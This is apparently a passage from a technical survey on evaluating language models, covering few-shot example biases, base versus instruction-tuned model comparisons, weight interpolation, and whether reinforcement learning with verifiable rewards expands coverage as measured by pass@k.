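Examples can also push a model towards particular answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters the same four film reviews as examples in different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. They trace such swings to three biases.

Models favour labels that appear often in the prompt (majority bias) and labels near its end (recency bias). When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model called nearly 90% of test reviews negative, so recency bias outweighed majority bias. Models also favour words that were common in pretraining. On a topic test with equal numbers of each class, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Majority bias explains why one example can be worse than none. On the same topic test,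 the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's class.

OLMES balances the correct answer letters across its five examples, which guards against majority bias. Balancing can't rule out recency bias, because a prompt with two positive reviews followed by two negative ones is also balanced, and it still biased GPT-3 towards answering Negative.

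Zhao and colleagues correct for all three biases by asking the model about an input with no content. They kept one negative and one positive example in the prompt and put "N/A" where the test review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. The correction divides each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A". Suppose the model gives a lukewarm review 58% for Positive and 42% for Negative (invented numbers):

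```
Positive:  0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
Negative:  0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10
```

Rescaled to add up to one, these become 46% and 54%, so the answer changes to Negative. The model now answers Positive only when its uncorrected probability for Positive is above 61.8%. This method is close to the PMI correction for cloze scores, which divides by an option's probability after "Answer:" alone, but it keeps the examples in the prompt, so the division also removes the bias they cause.

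With four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a news classification test from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Where GPT-3's accuracy was already above 90%, the correction made little difference, ranging from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 2.4. The result also depends on which empty input is used. On the news test without examples, accuracy was 48.5% uncorrected, 64.5% with "N/A" as the empty input, and 57.3% with "abc".

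The correction can't supply labels that the prompt leaves out. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), the report on a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters, used a similar correction. Examples helped on tasks with 2 and 15 classes, hurt on one with 67, and brought accuracy close to chance on one with 118. According to the report, the examples couldn't cover all the classes, so they biased the model towards the ones they did cover.

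### Which setting is fairer?

Whether a comparison between models and people is fair depends on what the people are given. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave both the same prompts, without examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked for that, while others asked a different question, such as whether the passage was sports news, or replaced the question with an irrelevant remark. Each participant saw only one test item before any others, to keep the test as zero-shot as possible for people too.

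People followed the instructions in the prompt. When it asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they scored 0% on the underlying task, because Webson and colleagues had picked items where the two questions have opposite answers. GPT-4 scored 100% with that prompt, so it had done the underlying task instead of answering the question in the prompt. Across all the misleading prompts, though, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other three models did. When the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about Middle English instead of a question, people defaulted to the underlying task and scored 79%, while the models scored 67% to 83%.

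Examples can also lead people to follow a rule that contradicts their instructions. In a small pilot, students answered 32 items, and some saw the correct answer to the underlying task after each one. A student who was told to judge paraphrases and got this feedback soon switched to the underlying task, while one without feedback kept judging paraphrases.

Webson and colleagues discuss an argument for few-shot testing by Andrew Lampinen, from *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). A language model has trained on a vast mixture of texts, so it may be unclear which continuation the tester wants after a bare question. The model could reasonably predict a blank line for someone to fill in, or a joke about the question. People in a laboratory, by contrast, know that they are in an experiment, and Webson and colleagues point out that they often get practice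 trials before the real ones. Withholding examples would then handicap only the model. Webson and colleagues largely agree that few-shot tests are the better probe of what a model can do, but they would keep zero-shot evidence as well, partly because examples have odd effects.

The argument against examples is that they teach the model the benchmark's conventions. They usually come from the benchmark's own training set, so they show how long its answers are, how often each label occurs and how it distinguishes one label from another, none of which an ordinary user would supply. Brown and colleagues list convenience and less exposure to accidental patterns among the advantages of testing without examples. Zhao and colleagues show that a model can also copy answers from the examples instead of doing the task. On a test of facts, half of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's answers repeated one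 of the four answers in its prompt, when only a quarter should have.

Each side is right about some tests, depending on what the examples tell the model. If an MMLU score is meant to measure knowledge of law, showing that answers are single letters removes a difficulty unrelated to law. But correctly labeled examples reveal part of the answer when a test measures whether a model classifies hate speech as the benchmark does. An evaluator can find out which is happening by rerunning the prompt with random labels.

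### Examples for base models, none for assistants

By convention, base models are tested few-shot because the examples are almost their only indication of what the evaluator wants. Post-trained models are tested zero-shot because they can follow a plain request, which is also what their users send.

A comparison across that line changes two things at once. Take these invented scores:

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
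|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 60% |
| Post-trained | 66% | 68% |

By convention, the developer would report 60% for the base model and 66% for the post-trained one, a gain of 6 points. If both models were given the same prompt, the gain would be 26 points without examples and 8 with them. The reported 6 points are the 26 gained from training minus the 20 the base model gained from its examples, and a reader who has only the two published scores can't work out either of those numbers.

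Zero-shot testing makes a tuned model's score depend more on how the request is worded. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 instructions from graduate students and compared them with phrasings that the models had seen in training. The new phrasings lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. On MMLU alone, the change ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.2, perhaps because requests to answer multiple-choice questions are worded much alike. In a test of the largest Flan-T5 model, familiar instructions for the wrong task even did better on average than unfamiliar ones for the right task. Sun and colleagues also cite work on a tuned T5 model that handled altered instructions well with examples but poorly without them.

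### Do strong models still need them?

For mathematics, the answer seems to be no. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on the full GSM8K test set and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The few-shot prompts also included as many as eight problems with worked solutions.

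Worked examples initially appeared to help on GSM8K, but the evaluation program took the last number in a response as the answer, and models without examples often put their answer in a box and then kept writing. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others. The examples had led the models to end their responses in a format the program could read. Before the fix, examples whose text was mostly "xxx" still helped if they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is", but not once that phrase was removed too.

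With the corrected program, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing examples. Most gave accuracy no higher than a prompt without examples. The occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions. Solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, made better examples than the traditional ones, but they seldom beat a prompt with none. Weaker and older models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B, still benefited from examples. They could follow the steps in a worked solution but struggled to produce such steps unaided.

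Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in them with "XXX" often did little harm, and Qwen2.5-7B gave them little attention while writing its answers. But in their GSM8K results, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, and only 91 questions were wrong both times. Adding the examples fixed 92 errors and introduced 91, so it changed the outcome on 14% of the test. The model therefore wasn't ignoring the examples, but this doesn't show that it learned from them, because almost any alteration to the prompt could cause a change that size.

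The advice is stronger for reasoning models, which these were not. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to avoid few-shot prompts because they make it worse at complex tasks. The model's training may explain this. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training begins with thousands of samples of conversational reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning. The model therefore already has its own way of working through a problem, and someone else's short solution may only interfere with it.

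That advice doesn't carry over to every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, getting 76.8% right with no examples and 91.3% with 30. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to settle its answer, but a review doesn't include the dataset's cutoff between its top two levels. The examples may have shown the model that cutoff, or they may only have made the list of levels clearer. Shuffling the labels on the 30 reviews would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should stay near 91% if the model needed only the list.

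## Do instruction-tuned models score higher than their base models?

On some benchmarks the answer seems obvious. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, asked 17 models 236 open questions about language and literature. In one of them, a speaker promises a long backstory and the listener replies "Drop the lore man". A complete answer has to mention two opposite readings, "tell me the backstory" and "leave it out". Experts graded every response from 0 to 2 against a reference answer by the question's author. These are some of the results, as percentages of the maximum score:

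| Model pair | Base, human graders | Tuned, human graders | Base, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Tuned, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7 | 40.5 | 7.9 | 34.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5 | 34.9 | 7.5 | 27.9 |

The judge graded a separate set of answers to reworded versions of the questions. Foster and colleagues conclude that expert linguistic analysis appears to require post-training.

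A score of 2.7% could mean that the base model knows almost nothing about linguistic analysis, or that it rarely wrote an answer. The prompt contained one question and no solved examples, and a base model may respond to such a prompt with more questions. The base models also had shorter output limits than the tuned ones, the instructions differed between models, and the human graders could see the models' names.

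Blank responses explain very little of the gap. When Foster and colleagues excluded every question that any model had left blank, both base models scored 2.9%. But a response that isn't blank may still not be an answer. LALA has no run in which the base models saw solved examples, so we can't tell from its results how much of the 38-point gap comes from the models' ability and how much from the form of their responses.

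### How much form can hide

In mathematics, the form of the response can account for a gap nearly that large. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It got 42% right on a single try. When they made every response begin with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks followed by "Okay", accuracy rose to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

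The two tokens contain no mathematics or instruction, but "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, so starting with it leads the model to work through the problem carefully. A response that starts with "Answer" tends to be short. The opening still helped when Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same number of tokens, so the extra length doesn't fully explain the improvement. The base model could already solve these problems, but its usual way of starting hid that. DeepSeek V3 Base may not have been trained on a comparable body of literary analysis, so the Olmo result shows only that a gap of this size can come from the form of a response.

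Worked examples can recover much of a base model's hidden ability without making it write like an assistant. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, which closed much of its gap to the tuned version. But the base model followed the required layout of numbered steps in at most 22% of cases, so the tuned model would still score far higher on a benchmark that gave marks for layout.

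### When the base model scores higher

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report the opposite result. They compared base and tuned versions across 16 models, with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 responses was correct. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, in percent:

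| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 61.9 | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.6 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama3-70B scores 32.7 points below its base model. With eight examples, the difference is under 4 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that the tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning.

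The tuned models' low scores probably reflect something in the test as well as their arithmetic, and the two groups did take different tests. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B got about 86% of the same problems right on a single try, without examples. A previous-generation model with almost nine times as many parameters should do better than the 58% it got in 20 tries.

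The base models used a branching decoder, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily, so every response starts differently. The tuned models sampled 20 responses at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the second token's chance drops to about one in a million, so most of the 20 responses would be near copies. For example, a hypothetical model that solves a problem in 60% of independent tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20, but if all 20 responses are copies of one try, its chance of success is still only 60%.

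The branching decoder comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), which reports that the decoder also improves tuned models and only partly closes the gap between base and tuned models. Munjal and colleagues say they left the test of identical sampling to future work.

The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a machine-readable layout with named fields, while the base models wrote freely and a small helper model picked out the first final answer. The eight examples may have helped the tuned models mainly by showing them how to answer. They raised Llama3-70B's score by 33 points without changing its weights, so a lack of ability can't explain that part of its shortfall.

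The choice of grading program also changed the results. On MATH-500, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one program and 0.8 points below with another, Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify reduced Qwen3-8B's deficit from 12.4 points to zero. Neither program is fully reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both programs rejected "C" when the reference answer was "(C)".

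Munjal and colleagues also report that most base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. However, their MedCalc table lists exactly the same scores in six of seven categories for two unrelated base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B. This looks like a copying error, so the medical results need checking before anyone relies on them.

Results that go against the test's bias are more convincing. The tuned Llama3-3B solved 67.2% of MATH-500 and its base model 29.0%, and the gap was still 30.6 points when Math-Verify graded the answers. More varied attempts and a helper to read the answers should have favoured the base model, so neither can explain its lower score. Tuning seems to bring a real gain in score for small models on hard problems.

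### Equal prompts on questions of fact

A base model can also score higher than its instruction-tuned version in a more even comparison. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) had models complete sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is" for 100 places. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per wording and counted the most common answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true area.

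When given the same unfinished sentences, the base model Gemma-3-27B got 88% right and the tuned version got 58%. The tuned version scored 59% through its chat interface, so an unsuitable prompt doesn't explain the difference. The base model gave the correct answer in at least one of a dozen samples for 95% of the places, and the tuned model did so for 69%. Khalil and Mourad infer that the tuned model forgot facts. A dozen samples can't show whether a fact is gone or has only become improbable, but a user is less likely to get it in either case.

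The size of the loss depends on how a developer tunes the model. Khalil and Mourad ran a complete fact-finding system, covering six types of fact, on four pairs of base and tuned models and changed only the weights. With tuning, scores fell by 8.5 points for both Gemma-3 models they tried and by 1.6 for Mistral Nemo, but did not fall for Gemma-2-27B. The system used sentence completion with solved examples, which suits a base model. However, a separate system they built around Gemma-3-27B's chat interface, with examples and a check on each candidate answer, also scored lower than the best base system (56.8% against 68.4%).

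This doesn't establish a general rule about knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about real-world statistical distributions and compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 3 27B. The tuned model scored at least as high as its base model in every pair, though all the models scored poorly.

### Mixing the two sets of weights

Tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so an experimenter can apply only part of the adjustment. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, did this with a method called partial adaptation. If W_B stands for the base model's weights and W_I for those of the instruction-tuned model, the weights of the mixture are

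```
W(λ) = (1 − λ) · W_B + λ · W_I
```

At λ = 0 this is the base model, and at λ = 1 the tuned one. A weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the tuned model becomes 0.24 at λ = 0.5. The method requires no further training. İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of λ on 18 models, using 21 language tasks with solved examples in the prompt. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture |
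|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 |

In the first two columns, where the prompt included examples, the base model scored higher in nine of the 18 pairs and the tuned model in the other nine, and the difference was never more than 4 points. Among the Llama models, the base version scored higher in all four pairs from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the tuned version in all five from Llama 3.1 onwards. Developers may have become better at tuning without damaging other abilities, but the base models also changed.

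Accuracy peaked below λ = 1 for all 18 models, often at 0.5 to 0.6. For 17 of them, a mixture beat both the base and the instruction-tuned model. For Mixtral 8x22B, the pure base model was best. The gains are at most 2.5 points over the better of the two original models, and picking the best of nine settings on the same tests inflates them a little, so the consistent position of the peak is stronger evidence than the size of the gains.

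The fully tuned model, however, was usually best at following instructions. İrsoy and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests with those of GPT-4. The few mixtures that beat the tuned model did so only slightly, with λ above 0.6. Choosing the λ with the best few-shot accuracy lowered the win rate by 0.9 points for Llama-3.3 70B and 16.6 points for Llama-2 70B. A smaller reduction in λ can keep most of both the few-shot gain and the win rate. At λ = 0.625, Llama-2 70B improved by 5.9% on the language tasks, relative to the tuned model, while its win rate fell by no more than 1%.

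İrsoy and colleagues suggest that full tuning makes a model forget some of its pretraining or answer too wordily for tasks that need a short, exact reply. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes, so a mixture's higher score doesn't prove that it recovered lost knowledge.

### Do tuned models share their base models' limits?

Two models with similar averages could still succeed on different tasks. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, therefore compared scores task by task. They carried out their own instruction tuning on versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, so that they knew which tasks the tuned models had practised. The main tuned models learned from 20,000 items drawn from 37 tasks. These are some of the results for Llama-2 13B, in percent:

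| Task | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

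Across tasks, the tuned model's scores correlated with those of the base model given examples, and the correlation was statistically significant. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what both tuned and base models can solve, and that the tuning data has some added influence on tuned models. On the tasks least like the tuning data, the tuned model solved nothing that the base model couldn't solve with examples.

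The first three rows fit that conclusion. Light tuning and a handful of examples brought out about the same performance on stories and social situations, and neither helped with shuffled objects. The last two rows fit less well, because on both SNLI and QNLI the tuned model scored above chance while the base model with examples did not. SNLI was among the tuning tasks, so training on it can explain the tuned model's 80.7%. QNLI was not, though it resembles tasks that were.

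A correlation also can't establish a limit, because it doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If tuning added 20 points on every task, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, and the tuned model would still be far better. Even two models that only guess will have correlated scores, because both will score 50% on tasks with two options and 14% on a task with seven. The same tasks may also be easy for unrelated models.

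A stricter test would check whether a tuned model's strengths resemble those of its own base model more than those of a base model from another company. If they did, that would be evidence that the tuned model inherits its strengths from its base model, but not that the base model sets a ceiling on its performance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned older models on little data, so their results are weak evidence about models with much longer post-training.

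### Controls for a fair comparison

Developers often test base and post-trained models with different procedures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), for example, scores its base models on MMLU by log-probability after five examples, but uses a language model to grade its reasoning models' written answers. Each procedure may suit its model, but the difference between two such scores reflects the change in procedure as well as the training.

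It is hard to give base and instruction-tuned models the same prompt because a base model hasn't learned the chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Even models that have learned the template don't always benefit from it. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), it lowered accuracy on all six models tested.

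The evaluator can test the tuned model with and without the template, as the study of false-belief reasoning did. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) does this to measure how well Qwen2.5 models' preferences match a reference ranking. The tuned model scored higher than the base model at every size with both prompts, but the template made the margins of the 3B and 7B tuned models much larger. The results therefore support ranking the tuned models above their base models, but the size of the lead depends on the prompt.

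Giving a base model and its trained version the same prompt can still favour the trained version if that prompt was also used in training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives both versions the same prompts, some of which also appeared in the training.

The base and instruction-tuned models need the same sampling method, number of tries and output limit, but the same temperature may not suit both. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that a DeepSeek reasoning model scored only 38% to 44% on 100 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding, whichever of three prompt formats it used. It attributes the low scores to the model's training, which favours sampling at a temperature of 0.6. An evaluator can try several temperatures for each model and choose one using separate questions, so that the choice doesn't inflate the final score.

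A base model also needs a rule for where its answer ends. Khalil and Mourad cut responses at the first line break, which works for a number or a short list. On RedSage-Bench, the same rule cut off Qwen3.6's reasoning, and the model scored zero.

The base and instruction-tuned models should each take the test with and without the same solved examples in the prompt. The four scores show whether tuning still helps when examples show the base model what kind of answer to give. Grading should also match, so if a helper model extracts the base model's answers, it should extract the tuned model's too. A person should check a sample of the responses marked wrong from each model.

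For LALA, these controls would mean giving DeepSeek V3 Base and DeepSeek V3 the same few solved questions and the same output limit, cutting off whatever the base model writes after its first answer, and hiding the models' names from the graders. If the base model then scored close to the tuned one, most of the 38-point gap came from the form of the base model's answers. If it stayed near 3%, there would be a much stronger case that post-training supplies the ability.

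## Does reinforcement learning add ability or make correct answers more frequent?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the model's answers, reliably raises scores on mathematics and programming. The model may be solving problems it couldn't solve before, or it may be solving problems more often that it previously solved only occasionally. An average over single attempts can't distinguish between these two effects.

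### One try, any try and every try

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding on all k tries is pᵏ.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. Training raises its success rate to 90% on A and lowers it to zero on B.

| Average over both problems | Base model | Trained model |
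|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 45% |
| At least one of 64 tries | 96% | 50% |
| All of four tries | almost 0% | 33% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on one try, but with 14 or more tries the base model is more likely to find a correct answer. The base model is therefore the better choice for a programmer who can run tests on 64 attempts and keep one that passes, while the trained model is better for someone who will act on a single answer.

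Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of responses:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. If an evaluator samples n responses and c of them are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 responses, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimated chance that all k responses are correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The evaluator then averages the estimates over the problems.

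### When base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared the pass@k of models trained with reinforcement learning with that of the models they started from. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and image problems. The trained models scored higher with one try, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

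Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on other problems from that collection and on MATH-500. These are the scores as training went on, in percent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one try | Omni-MATH, any of 256 | MATH-500, one try | MATH-500, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
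| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain in single-try accuracy and had lost almost no coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once. Further training raised single-try accuracy by a few points and lowered coverage at 256 tries by about as much. With a different training algorithm, Reinforce++, the trained model finished 0.6 points ahead of the base model at 256 tries on both tests, so the claim that base models always do better with many tries is too strong even for this experiment. The results better support the conclusion that coverage hardly grows while single-try accuracy more than doubles.

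The overlap between the solved problems also suggests that reinforcement learning did not add ability. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

The training method helps to explain this. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to a problem, and each correct response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The update depends on how far a response's reward lies from the group's average:

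```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns nothing from a problem when every response is wrong, because all the rewards equal the mean and all the advantages are zero. If the model's success rate on a problem is 5%, a group of eight responses includes at least one correct one about a third of the time, but if the rate is 0.1%, this happens less than 1% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve.

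This explains why coverage grows slowly, but not why it can shrink. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers an explanation that treats a model as a mixture of strategies shared across problems. The strategies' probabilities add up to one, so making one strategy more frequent makes another rarer. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every update that raises average accuracy on one try lowers the chance of solving some problem. The proof doesn't apply if one strategy does at least as well as the others on every problem, because the model can then use it more often without becoming less likely to solve any of them. Whether real models meet the theorem's conditions has to be tested empirically.

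### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on this contest could be very weak evidence of ability.

Yue and colleagues looked for such guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with a success rate under 5%. The base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of six on AIME after they removed problems that were easy to guess. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

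Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, graded the reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. An 8-billion-parameter language model checked each chain of reasoning several times. When they graded answers alone, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. But the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 tries, when they also graded the reasoning.

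On MATH-500 and on AMC23, an easier contest, the advantage was much less clear because the base model also soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. The result also comes from only one pair of models and depends on a fairly small grader, which might reject a correct solution for skipping steps. Guessing probably explains some of the base model's success on AIME, but it can't explain the programming results.

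Training that rewards only the final answer can still improve the reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30% of the time. Sound reasoning then receives more reward on average, so training makes it more likely, even though no one grades the reasoning itself. Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for large groups of responses. They acknowledge that training can also reinforce bad reasoning if it reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

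### Does longer training extend coverage?

The 2025 paper "ProRL" argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too early. It reported that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, could solve problems it couldn't solve before once it was trained for much longer than usual.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested this with up to 16,384 tries per question. Some of them had also worked on ProRL. They compared the second ProRL model with its starting model on about 3,400 questions and sorted the questions by which model ever succeeded:

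| Outcome | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both models succeeded | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model succeeded | 48 |
| Only the starting model succeeded | 175 |
| Neither succeeded | 793 |

Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. A model can by chance fail a question that it rarely answers correctly, so some questions would change category even if the two models were identical. But chance alone would not produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

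The effects of training can differ greatly between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model got 96% right on one try and its starting model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on one try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of tries. Longer training extended coverage on a few kinds of task, but with larger losses elsewhere.

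*MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects competition problems that popular open base models are unlikely to solve in 1,024 tries. Several trained models, including ProRL's, made no substantial progress on them. Training for more steps may not help. According to *BroRL* (2025), the ProRL model stopped improving after 3,000 steps but began to improve again when the number of responses per problem rose from 16 to 512. The average mathematics score rose by only about half a point, and an average score doesn't show whether coverage grew.

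### Training on problems the model can't solve

Experiments in 2026 tried to change which problems models learn from during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observe that if a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 1 at that success rate. More training on the problem can't improve coverage, but it can make the model's responses less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

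They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so the total fell despite these gains. When they trained only on problems where all eight responses in the current group were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. This training made the sampled wrong responses less likely, since there were no correct ones to reward.

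Their full method gives such problems most of the weight. On Minerva, it raised accuracy on one try from 24.4% to 37.1% and barely changed pass@256, which went from 80.9% to 81.1%. A standard algorithm had lowered pass@256 to 72.4%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping coverage that ordinary training loses. The trained model matched or beat the base model at every k they tested, so either this method doesn't meet the conditions of Liu's theorem or the base model would overtake it beyond 256 tries.

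Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 tries, trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a 0.5-point drop under ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ability, while reinforcement learning only made the model use it more reliably. That would fit Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model samples solutions it can already produce, while learning from a teacher can give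 it new ones.

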